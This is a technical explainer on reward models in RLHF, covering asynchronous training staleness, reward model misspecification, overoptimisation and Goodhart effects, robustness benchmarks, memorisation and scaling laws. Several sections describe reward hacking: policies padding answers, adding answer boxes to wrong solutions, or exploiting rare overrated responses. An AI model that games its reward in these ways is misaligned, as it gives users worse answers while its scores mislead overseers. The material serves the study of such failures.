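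Corrections can considerably extend the limit on how old responses can be. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, trace the instability to extreme importance ratios. Their method estimates how many fresh responses a stale batch is worth and lowers the learning rate when that number falls. Training remained stable with responses 128 updates old. Yang and colleagues tighten PPO's clipping for the tokens whose probabilities have changed most. Their best version scored 35.8% on a mathematics competition benchmark with a delay of one update and 34.8% with a delay of eight. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that an off-policy method matched or outperformed GRPO on competition mathematics and code while learning from fewer samples.

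Generation and training software can calculate slightly different probabilities from identical parameters, so some of the mismatch is unrelated to age. This difference affects the importance ratio as if the policy had changed. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer, the estimated final pass rate rose from 0.52 to 0.61. A completely synchronous system could have the same problem if it used separate software for generation and training.

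Critic-free methods can also be harder to schedule. GRPO can't calculate an advantage until every response in a group is complete, so finished responses become more stale while they wait for the slowest one. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this as a weakness of GRPO in asynchronous training. Methods like FlashREINFORCE avoid the wait by generating one response per prompt. The FlashREINFORCE experiments used responses about four updates old for long reasoning and about eight updates old for a 30-billion-parameter model.

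Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes from mathematics with automatic checks, so the limits may differ for RLHF with a learned reward model. Chat responses are usually shorter, so asynchronous training has less idle time to recover, but importance ratios also have fewer tokens over which to drift. A learned reward model also adds a source of error that staleness experiments with exact checks can't measure. Noukhovitch and colleagues did use a learned reward model in their tests, and their results support overlapping generation and training by a single update more firmly than the much longer delays in later work.

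## Why do reward models misjudge responses unlike those they were trained on?

A reward model learns from comparisons of one set of responses and then scores a different set, because the policy's responses change as the policy trains. The scores remain useful only if the patterns the reward model learned also hold for the new responses, and a pattern that holds perfectly in the training data can fail badly elsewhere.

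### When longer stops being better

Suppose a response's quality depends only on its length $L$, measured in hundreds of words, and the true reward is

$$R(L)=L-\frac{L^2}{4}.$$

The true reward rises with length to a peak of 1 at 200 words, then falls. Beyond 400 words it is negative, lower than the reward for an empty response. The starting policy never writes more than 100 words, so people compare only responses with $L$ between 0 and 1.

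Suppose a reward model can only multiply a response's length by a constant, $r(L)=wL$. Liu and colleagues point out that fitting a linear reward model to comparisons amounts to logistic regression on the differences between two responses' features, which here means the difference in their lengths. If lengths are spread evenly over the training range and people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry probabilities, the fitted $w$ is about 0.75.

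| Length $L$ | True reward | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 3.00 |
| 6 | −3.00 | 4.50 |

For responses of up to 100 words, the reward model ranks every pair correctly, and its predicted preference probabilities are within two percentage points of the true ones. A test on held-out responses of similar length would show almost no error.

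The true difference between two responses is

$$R(L_1)-R(L_2)=(L_1-L_2)\left(1-\frac{L_1+L_2}{4}\right).$$

When the two lengths add up to more than 400 words, the shorter response is better, but the reward model prefers the longer one. Its accuracy is therefore 0% on pairs where both responses are longer than 200 words, compared with 50% for random guessing. Unfamiliar responses can reverse a reward model's ranking as well as make its scores noisy. When the ranking is reversed, reinforcement learning steadily pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

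Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) also use answer length to illustrate this kind of failure in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. In other experiments with InstructGPT's setup, they had seen optimised policies write very long answers even when a short one would have been preferable. They class this as a form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target.

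### More comparisons of the same kind

A million more comparisons of short responses would leave the slope at about 0.75, because that slope fits those responses best. The best-fitting line has a slope of about 0.25 for lengths between 1 and 2, and about −0.25 for lengths between 2 and 3. A reward model fitted to the starting policy's responses is therefore wrong for a policy that writes 250 words, however much data it was trained on.

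Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make the argument in general form. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\pi}(\theta)$ be the reward model's expected loss, with parameters $\theta$, on comparisons of responses from policy $\pi$. Let $\theta^{\circ}$ minimise this loss for the starting policy $\pi_1$, and let $\theta^{*}$ minimise it for the current policy $\pi_i$. By definition,

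$$\mathcal{L}_{\pi_i}(\theta^{\circ})\ge\mathcal{L}_{\pi_i}(\theta^{*}).$$

More comparisons from the starting policy bring the fitted reward model closer to $\theta^{\circ}$, but the policy update requires $\theta^{*}$. The two are generally equal only for the first update, when the current policy is still the starting policy. After that, the estimate is statistically inconsistent, meaning it does not converge to $\theta^{*}$ as the dataset grows. The policy gradient generally has the same problem, because it uses the reward model's scores. Ackermann and colleagues conclude that RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited comparisons and unlimited reinforcement learning.

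This argument assumes that the reward model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces people's preferences exactly. If some setting did, it would minimise the loss for both policies. A large neural network can represent far more than a straight line, so the loss from misspecification could be small, and the inequality does not show how large it is. Some misspecification seems unavoidable, though, because disagreement among raters can produce cycles of preferences that no set of scores can match.

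A more flexible reward model, with a term for $L^2$, could represent the true reward exactly, but it would have to learn the bend in the curve from short responses. Between 0 and 1, the curve is never more than 0.07 points from the straight line. By the usual standard-error formula for logistic regression, the estimated bend would reach twice its standard error only after roughly 24,000 comparisons. With much less data, the model could easily place the peak at the wrong length or predict no peak.

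### Small average errors and large losses

Regret is the difference in true reward between the best available policy and the policy that training produces. In the length example, a policy that is limited to 600 words and fully maximizes the reward model's score will write 600 words, for a true reward of −3. The best policy would write 200 words and get 1, so the regret is 4. If the limit is 1,000 words, the regret is 16. The reward model's error on its training data is the same in both cases.

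The KL penalty is meant to prevent such extreme changes, but it can fail when the reward model makes even a small error on a rare response. Suppose nearly all the reference model's responses have a true reward of 0, and the reward model scores them correctly. One response in 10,000 is bad, with a true reward of −1, but the reward model gives it 0.2. The mean squared error is $1.2^2/10{,}000$, or about 0.00014, and the reward model misranks only about one random pair in 5,000.

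At InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the bad response by $e^{0.2/0.02}=e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Its probability rises from 0.01% to 69%, and the average true reward falls from 0 to −0.69. The response is now about 6,900 times as likely, which raises the mean squared error on the policy's own responses by the same factor, to 0.99. This is the worst case the coverage bound allows. Real training may stop before this optimum, but the calculation shows why low error on the original responses can't guarantee low regret. Ackermann and colleagues name Fluri and colleagues (2025) among earlier researchers who discussed overoptimisation as a consequence of this kind of distribution shift.

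### Selecting for errors on familiar responses

A reward model can score a response too highly even when the response resembles its training data. Every score contains some error, and choosing the response with the highest score favours responses whose errors are positive. Best-of-$n$ has this problem even when its candidates come from the policy that supplied the training data.

Gao and colleagues analyse a simple case in which the proxy reward is $\hat{X}=X+Z$, the sum of the true reward and an independent error. If both are normally distributed, the expected true reward of a response with proxy score $\hat{x}$ is

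$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid\hat{X}=\hat{x}]=\mathbb{E}[X]+\big(\hat{x}-\mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

The fraction at the end is the share of score variance that comes from real differences in quality. If the true reward and the error have equal variances, the fraction is one half, so a score 4 points above the mean predicts a true gain of 2. If the error has three times the variance of the true reward, the same score predicts a true gain of 1. The formula also holds approximately when the true reward is normal and the error stays within a narrow range.

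When true reward and scoring error both have a variance of 1, the winning response in best-of-100 sampling scores about 3.5 points above average. Its true reward is only about 1.8 points above average, roughly half the gain in score. If the scores contained no error, the winner's true reward would be about 2.5 points above average.

According to this formula, the expected true reward always rises with the proxy reward, only more slowly. The formula therefore can't explain why true reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments while the proxy reward kept rising. They expect that failures outside the training distribution mainly caused the fall, although they didn't separate these failures from the effect the formula describes. A large reward model supplied the labels in those experiments and always marked the response it scored higher as the better one, so the errors came from the smaller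 proxy reward models' limited size and training data, not from inconsistent human judgments.

Collecting more comparisons should reduce random errors on familiar responses, but it does less to correct a systematic mistake about what makes a response good. Gao and colleagues give the example of informative answers, which tend to be longer. A reward model could learn to use length as a sign of quality, and a policy could then raise its score by padding its answers.

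### Heavy-tailed errors

The simple formula also assumes that very large errors are extremely rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study what happens when they are not. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an error larger than $z$ falls more slowly than any exponential:

$$\lim_{z\to\infty}e^{tz}\,P(Z>z)=\infty\quad\text{for every }t>0.$$

Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed. If errors are heavy-tailed, so that the proxy scores are too, there are policies whose average proxy reward is as high as we like while their KL divergence from the reference model is as close to zero as we like. To construct one, choose a high threshold $z$ and raise the total probability of responses that score above it to $c/z$. These responses score at least $z$, so they add at least $c$ to the average. The cost is approximately

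$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\frac{c}{z}\log\frac{c/z}{P(\text{score}>z)}.$$

Suppose the chance that a reference response scores above $z$ is $1/z^3$, which is a heavy tail. With $c=5$ and a threshold of 1,000, the new policy gives responses scoring above the threshold a probability of 0.5%, up from one in a billion. This raises the average score by about 7.5 points, with a KL divergence from the reference policy of only 0.07 nats. With a threshold of one million, the score rises by the same amount and the divergence falls to 0.00015 nats.

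If the tail is exponential, so that the probability of a score above $z$ is $e^{-z}$, putting 0.5% of the probability above 1,000 raises the average score by 5 points and adds about 5 nats to the KL divergence from the reference model. The penalty is now substantial because scores that high are almost impossible under the reference model.

In the heavy-tailed case, the policy behaves like the reference model nearly all the time but occasionally produces a response with an enormous error. The policy's proxy reward is huge, even though its true reward may be no higher than the reference model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They prove that such policies exist, but not that PPO would find one.

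If errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, gradually weakening the KL penalty raises the optimal policy's true reward without limit. Without independence, having errors that average zero at every level of quality does not guarantee this result.

Suppose the true reward follows a standard normal distribution. The reward model scores responses accurately if their true reward is below −1 or above 1, but for the mediocre responses in between, its errors have a standard deviation of 2. A response that scores above 6 is then about a million times more likely to be a mediocre one with a large error than an excellent one with an accurate score. Raising the threshold further can't lift the average true reward above its limit of 1, the top of the mediocre range. Kwa and colleagues, who devised this example, incorrectly give the limit as 0,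 but with either limit, selecting for ever higher scores stops improving quality.

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed, as were the smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens. The distribution of the larger model's scores for random strings was ambiguous. A search for token sequences with unusually high scores found no easy exploit. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02 points.

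These tests suggest that the errors are light-tailed, but they measure the scores, not the errors, and the search covered a tiny fraction of possible text. Light-tailed errors would not make true reward fall if they were independent of quality, so Kwa and colleagues think the errors depend on quality. In the length example, the reward model's error is $(L^2-L)/4$, which keeps growing as extra words lower the true reward, so selecting for high scores also selects for bad responses.

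### New prompts, new models and new wording

Several groups have measured how accurate explicit reward models remain on unfamiliar data. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, separate four situations that a single test set can mix together:

| Test | Prompts | Models that wrote the responses |
|---|---|---|
| In-domain | Same as in training | Same as in training |
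| New prompts | Different | Same |
| New responses | Same | Different |
| Both new | Different | Different |

Hong and colleagues call a reward model overoptimised when its accuracy keeps improving in-domain but gets worse in the other settings. They trace the problem to the hidden state, the internal representation whose dot product with the final layer's weights gives the score. Doubling every number in the hidden state therefore doubles the score without changing the hidden state's direction.

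The Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores of two correctly ranked responses widens, so training can lower the loss by making some hidden states much larger than others. Hong and colleagues identify this spread in size as the main source of overoptimisation. They add a penalty that keeps the sum of the scores in each training batch close to zero, which discourages extreme scores.

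The penalty improved accuracy in all four settings, and by more than 5% on difficult preference tasks for reward models with 8 billion parameters. A policy trained with the more robust reward model wrote 40% shorter responses on AlpacaEval 2.0, and its win rate rose by 7%. The results support the claim that extreme scores cause harm. They are weaker evidence that the size of the hidden state is the main cause, because a penalty on extreme scores could help in other ways.

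Reward models can misjudge even familiar content when its form changes. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) alters pairs of responses from RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models, in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. Some changes are natural, such as paraphrases and typing errors, and others are deliberately awkward, such as adding the comment "bad" after every line of correct code.

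Ten of the best reward models on RewardBench, where leading models score 95% or more, were tested on altered versions of the benchmark. Models of all types and sizes lost accuracy, sometimes falling well below the 50% expected from guessing. One reason is visible in the mathematics questions, where every correct solution puts its final answer in a box and every incorrect one puts it under a heading. Swapping the two formats reduced one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. That model had apparently learned to treat the box as evidence of a correct answer, and a policy can easily add a box to a wrong one.

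A reward model that Wu and colleagues trained in the usual way shows how much depends on the type of change:

| Category | Original accuracy | Average after all changes | Drop from paraphrasing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 5.0 points |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 6.6 points |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 11.8 points |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 4.9 points |

Paraphrasing is probably the closest of these tests to ordinary variation in a policy's writing, and it usually did less damage than the stranger changes. But if an odd format raises the score, training will make the policy use it more often, so the stranger changes matter more than their frequency in normal text would suggest.

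Another difficulty is that people's preferences differ. *RMGAP* (2026) tests 24 reward models on diverse preferences, using 1,097 cases, each with four responses in different styles and several wordings of the prompt. The best model ranked 70.0% of pairs correctly and picked the best response 49.3% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. The best conventional reward model, which outputs a single score, ranked only 65.9% of pairs correctly on reasoning tasks. The preferences these models learned evidently transfer only partly to prompts that call for another style.

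Measurements during reinforcement learning are rarer. In *MetaRM*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) sampled two responses to each of 1,000 prompts at successive stages of training and recorded the difference between their scores. The variance of these differences fell during training. They interpret this as the reward model losing its ability to tell the policy's new responses apart. But the responses may also have become more alike, in which case a good reward model would give them similar scores. Judging between these explanations would require new human comparisons of the later responses.

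### What reward models memorise

Liu and colleagues use a running example from PRISM, a dataset of human preferences, in which a user asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source, and the user prefers this answer. The preferred response is more up to date, longer and more cautious, and it comes from a stronger model. A reward model could use any of these differences to predict the choice, and it is impossible to tell from this comparison alone which one mattered to the user.

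Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, investigated which differences reward models do use. They trained 25 copies of a reward model based on Llama-3.2-1B, each on a different random selection of the data. Every pair of responses appeared in the training data of 20 copies and was missing from that of the other five. Their measure of memorisation is

$$\text{memorisation}=p_{\text{seen}}-p_{\text{unseen}},$$

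where each $p$ is the average probability that the relevant copies gave to the person's choice. If copies trained on a pair gave the choice 95% and the other copies gave it 40%, the memorisation score would be 0.55. Such a pair teaches the reward model an answer that it could not have worked out from the rest of the data.

Verhoeven and colleagues applied this measure to 57,900 pairs from PRISM and 137,000 from the Community Alignment dataset. Most pairs had low memorisation scores, because the reward models also predicted them well without training on them. The researchers then fitted a second model to find which properties of the responses, users and datasets were associated with high or low scores.

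Which language model wrote a response was an especially strong predictor in PRISM, which has responses from 21 models. The reward models had learned these models' styles and associated some of them with higher quality. They were much worse at predicting preferences in unseen pairs when the user preferred the response from a generally less popular model, and they tended to memorise such exceptions in the training data.

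That shortcut has little value in RLHF, where one policy writes all the responses. It could do harm if the policy can raise its score by copying the surface style of a popular model. Verhoeven and colleagues found that the reward models did worse on PRISM pairs in which both responses came from the same model.

In Community Alignment, both responses in a pair always came from the same model, but another artefact appeared. The reward models had trouble with unseen pairs from users whose education had stopped at secondary school or earlier. Almost all of these users had joined in a second round of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in their English or in the topics they discussed, so they think the reward models memorised traits of that group.

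The reward models also relied too much on simple signs of quality. On unseen pairs, they tended to prefer longer, more complex responses and responses that complied with the request. They had to memorise cases in which people preferred a short answer or a refusal. Much as in the length example, a model can learn a rule that works for most of the training data and memorise the exceptions one by one, but it then applies the rule to new responses.

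Verhoeven and colleagues were surprised that reward models memorised easy pairs the most, meaning those in which the user rated one response far above the other. They argue that a reward model should use its capacity for subtle cases instead. In PRISM, the training objective included the size of the user's preference, which could partly explain the result. But the same pattern appeared in Community Alignment, where the reward model had no direct access to that information.

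The study's memorisation scores are noisy because each pair was missing from only five copies. The properties that Verhoeven and colleagues examined explain only 39% of the variation in these scores in PRISM and 33% in Community Alignment. The results are associations, so they do not prove what caused the reward models' judgments. A smaller experiment with a larger Llama model led to the same conclusions, but both datasets are small compared with what commercial developers may use.

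### Does benchmark accuracy predict training results?

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, and there is some support for this. Gao and colleagues suggested that reward models with the same held-out loss would withstand optimisation equally well, whether that loss came from a larger model or more data. They found what they called weak evidence for this in best-of-1,000 experiments. Their held-out data came from the same source as the training data, and a consistent judge labelled it, so accuracy on public benchmarks may be a weaker guide to how well a reward model withstands optimisation.

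The *reWordBench* experiments include a clear exception, in which the reward model that was more accurate on RewardBench was less useful. Wu and colleagues trained a second reward model to give similar scores to a response and its paraphrase. On the original RewardBench, it was 1.7 to 5.7 points less accurate than the ordinary model, depending on the category. After the texts were altered, it did better than the ordinary model in three of the four categories. When they used such models to align a policy, the resulting responses won up to 59% of comparisons with those from a policy aligned using the ordinary model.

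Benchmarks can also overstate accuracy because their prompts resemble the training data. *RewardBench 2* (2025), cited by Verhoeven and colleagues, reports that performance fell markedly after prompts similar to those in common training datasets were removed. This makes the benchmark a better test of how reward models handle unfamiliar prompts. But it still uses a fixed set of responses, while the responses that matter in RLHF depend on the policy and on the reward model itself.

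Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. If one reward model's scores are ten times another's, both rank every pair the same way and have the same accuracy. But multiplying the scores by ten has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing $\beta$ by ten. Larger gaps therefore allow the policy to move much further from the reference model, while very small gaps may barely change it. A developer can correct a uniform difference by adjusting $\beta$, but no single value of $\beta$ can correct gaps that are too large for some prompts and too small for others.

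An average over pairs also gives little weight to rare responses. The reward model that overrated one bad response in 10,000 would be about 99.98% accurate on random pairs, yet its optimal policy would produce that response more than two-thirds of the time. To find such an error before training, a developer would need to search for responses that the reward model scores unusually highly and have people check them.

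## How does true quality change as optimisation goes on?

True quality usually rises, levels off and then falls, while the proxy reward keeps rising. The reward model's scores do not show when quality starts to fall, so researchers can locate that point only with a second judge whose scores are not used in training.

Stiennon and colleagues used human judgments to measure true quality. They trained summarisation policies with different coefficients on the KL penalty, so some policies stayed close to the reference model and others moved far from it. As the coefficient decreased, labellers' preference for the summaries rose and then fell. For the most heavily optimised policies, the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with labellers' judgments.

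Every point on such a curve needs new human ratings, and small differences in preference take many ratings to detect. Gao and colleagues wanted enough points to fit formulas, so they replaced the human raters with a model.

### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth and called its score the gold reward. They used this model to label pairs of responses from the policy, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. This produced 100,000 synthetic comparisons, of which they kept 10% for testing. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the comparisons as they would on human labels. Finally, they optimised a policy against one of the proxies and scored the results with both that proxy and the gold model.

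They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1, so a gold score of 1 is one standard deviation above the starting policy's average. Most experiments used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters and either best-of-$n$ or PPO. The PPO runs had no KL penalty, except in one set of experiments that tested its effect.

The horizontal axis of the resulting curves is based on the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-$n$, this has a formula. Let $u$ be the share of the starting policy's responses that a given response beats on proxy score. For a random response, $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ responses has a rank below $u$ only if all $n$ do, which has probability $u^n$, so its density is $nu^{n-1}$ and

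$$\mathrm{KL}=\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The derivation assumes no two responses tie. Ties and repeated responses can make the true divergence smaller, and *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) presents the expression as an upper bound. The expression gives 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000 responses and 10.0 nats for the best of 60,000. Beyond small $n$, each further nat takes about 2.7 times as many responses.

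### Two curves and their peaks

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward follows

$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{bon}}-\beta_{\mathrm{bon}}d)\qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}-\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\log d)$$

for best-of-$n$ and reinforcement learning respectively. The coefficients come from fitting the curves to measurements, and these $\beta$s have nothing to do with the coefficient of the KL penalty. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first and $\beta$ how strongly the reward model's errors pull it back. Gao and colleagues attribute the $\beta$ term mostly to failures outside the training distribution, while selection on noise lowers $\alpha$.

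The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-$n$, the slope is $\alpha-2\beta d$, so the peak and its height are

$$d=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta},\qquad R=\frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta$, which gives

$$d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1},\qquad R=\beta\,e^{\alpha/\beta-1}.$$

Suppose $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$ for best-of-$n$. These values are invented, but they give a curve of a plausible shape:

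| Responses per prompt, $n$ | KL divergence (nats) | $d$ | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

Ten responses already achieve 83% of the possible gain. Quality falls slowly as $n$ grows past the peak, so a developer who generated 1,000 responses instead of 147 would waste computation but lose little quality. If a better reward model halved $\beta$, the peak would be twice as high but at 16 nats, and reaching it would take 24 million responses per prompt. In practice, best-of-$n$ with a good reward model may therefore never reach the point where quality starts to fall.

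Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further from its starting point because each update starts from an already changed policy. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.2$, which are also invented values, the gold reward peaks at 0.90 after 20 nats, falls to 0.39 by 100 nats and returns to zero at 148. Beyond 148 nats, the gold model scores the policy below the one it started from, and nothing in the algorithm stops training from continuing.

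Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-$n$ law using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it predicted the results well when they later extended the experiment to $n=60{,}000$. The law for reinforcement learning has weaker support. They chose it after trying several alternatives, some of which extrapolated worse, and it can't be right near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

They found no comparably good formula for the proxy reward, which grows roughly in proportion to $d$, but a straight line did not fit well enough to extrapolate. This limits how developers can use the laws. Locating the peak requires $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and estimating them requires measurements of true quality. A developer training on human preferences has few of these measurements.

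### Reward model size, data and policy size

Larger proxy reward models gave higher peaks in true quality. For best-of-$n$, both coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, one value of $\alpha$ fitted every size, and only $\beta$ fell as the reward model grew. The formula for the peak's position has $\beta$ in an exponent, so modest changes in $\beta$ move the peak a long way. In the example above, lowering $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106 and raises its height from 0.90 to 1.55.

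More comparisons also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Averaged across sizes, one pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a test loss of 0.686, close to the 0.693 from random guessing. Four passes over the same data lowered the loss only to 0.684 and left the gold reward unchanged, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave a loss of 0.655 and a substantially better policy. Larger reward models needed about as many comparisons as smaller ones to get past the threshold, but Gao and colleagues warn that this contradicted other internal results and could be an artefact of their setup.

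The policy's size mattered less than expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with better responses than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation. But the gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost identical, so the larger policy did not exploit the reward model faster. Because only two sizes were tested, a trend could still appear in much larger policies.

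### The KL penalty as early stopping

Without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. A penalty slowed this growth, and a strong enough penalty made the divergence level off.

Gao and colleagues found that, with different penalties, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so the penalty gave no measured gain in quality at a given distance. A policy that had settled at a given divergence under a strong penalty was about as good as an unpenalised policy passing through the same divergence as it moved further away. The paper describes the penalty's effect on the gold score as "akin to early stopping".

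At the same divergence, penalised policies had higher proxy scores than unpenalised ones but no measurable gain in gold reward. A developer comparing settings by proxy score would conclude that the penalty made training more efficient, when it had only widened the gap between proxy score and true quality.

Under this reading, a KL penalty is still useful in practice, because a run that levels off does not need someone to stop it at the right moment. But choosing the penalty coefficient requires the same knowledge as choosing when to stop. The result comes from one policy size and one reward model size, both 1.2 billion parameters, and Gao and colleagues caution that it could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. PPO's own limit on each update also slows the growth in KL divergence, even without an explicit penalty. Gao and colleagues could not explain why this limit seemed to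 cause less overoptimisation than the penalty.

The same experiments show why a KL divergence that is safe for one method may not be safe or even useful for another. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-$n$ to achieve the same improvement, about ten times as much according to Lambert in *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF. Stiennon and colleagues had earlier found that PPO moved further than best-of-$n$ at equal reward.

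Some of a policy's divergence from the reference model has nothing to do with quality. If a policy learns to open every response with a harmless phrase that the reference model uses once in 1,000 responses, the phrase alone adds 6.9 nats. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour a great deal while adding little divergence. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of divergence, reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between the two scores but reached a higher peak gold reward.

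### How much optimisation can a dataset support?

In 2022, Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean relationship between that number and the coefficients in their laws. A developer with 50,000 comparisons could not work out from their results how far to let the policy move.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, published in September, propose a relationship. For $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, they find that the attainable gain in true reward grows as

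$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}.$$

If $K$ is smaller than $\log M$, moving the policy further could make better use of the data. If $\log M$ is smaller, the comparisons contain too little information to make moving it further worthwhile.

The theory behind this treats training as a selection problem. Each possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability $p$. The starting policy selects responses independently of their rewards, so its average true reward is $\mu$, and $\Delta$ is the trained policy's average gain over it.

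One half of the proof concerns the KL budget. A standard inequality limits how much a change in distribution can raise an average. For any positive number $t$,

$$t\,\Delta\;\le\;K+\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{t(R-\mu)}\big]\;\le\;K+\frac{t^2s^2}{2},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $R$ is the true reward of its response, and the last step uses the normal distribution. Dividing by $t$ gives $\Delta\le K/t+ts^2/2$. The right-hand side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/s$, so

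$$\Delta\le s\sqrt{2K}.$$

This limit applies even to a perfect reward model, and best-of-$n$ comes close to it. Choosing the best of 100 responses produces a KL divergence of 3.6 nats, which limits the gain to 2.7 standard deviations. The actual gain with error-free scores is 2.5. The formula also explains why gold reward can rise at most in proportion to $d$, and it accounts for the shape of the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves.

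The other half concerns the data. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit any given prompt. The comparisons reveal nothing about the rest, whose expected reward remains $\mu$. So the policy can do no better than choose the best of the responses that appear in the data, and the highest of $N$ normal draws is only about $s\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean. The exact bound is

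$$\Delta\le s\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}.$$

Both limits hold at once, so the smaller one binds.

Aouad and colleagues construct a policy that gets near the limits. They use the whole dataset to compare every pair among $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, which reveals their complete ranking. The policy then draws about $e^K$ of the suitable responses at random and gives the highest-ranked one, which keeps its KL divergence within $K$. Its gain has the same form as the upper limit, with $\log(p\sqrt{2M})$ in place of $\log(1+2pM)$. Taking a square root inside a logarithm only halves the logarithm, so for large budgets the gain is within a factor of about $\sqrt2$ of the limit. With noisy labels, ranking responses by their share of wins gives the same growth, with a constant that depends on the noise.

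The recommendation is to let $K$ grow in step with $\log(pM)$. Best-of-$n$ has a KL divergence of about $\log n-1$, so by this rule the number of responses worth generating grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

The formula describes the best attainable gain, which never falls as optimisation goes on. The theory's ideal proxy gives each response its expected true reward given the comparisons. A policy that maximised this proxy too hard would stop improving, but it would not get worse on average. True quality falls in real experiments because the reward models, unlike this ideal, give confident scores to responses about which the data provides little information.

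### Testing the data law

To test the effect of dataset size, Aouad and colleagues used Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold model and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on datasets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 real user prompts, which made 300 separate pairs per prompt. For each trained proxy, they generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, tried best-of-$n$ at many values of $n$ and recorded the highest average gold reward.

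With the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy and noiseless labels, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation across ten datasets, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. For all three proxies, noiseless labels gave fits between 97% and 99%. Noisy labels, which reversed about a third of the comparisons, lowered the fit to 95% or 96% for the two smaller proxies.

The main practical lesson is that returns grow slowly. Increasing the number of comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000, a factor of 500, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ from 2.53 to 3.55 (using the natural logarithm), or only about 40%. Another 40% would take around 63 billion comparisons.

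The gain in quality may not be exactly 40%, because the fitted curves also include a constant. Another reason for caution is that the theoretical limit on the gain depends on $pM$. If a response suits only 1% of prompts, this limit rises from 2.3 standard deviations at 600 comparisons to 4.2 at 300,000, an increase of 84%. More data therefore matters more when little of it applies to any one prompt, although the limit still grows far more slowly than the dataset.

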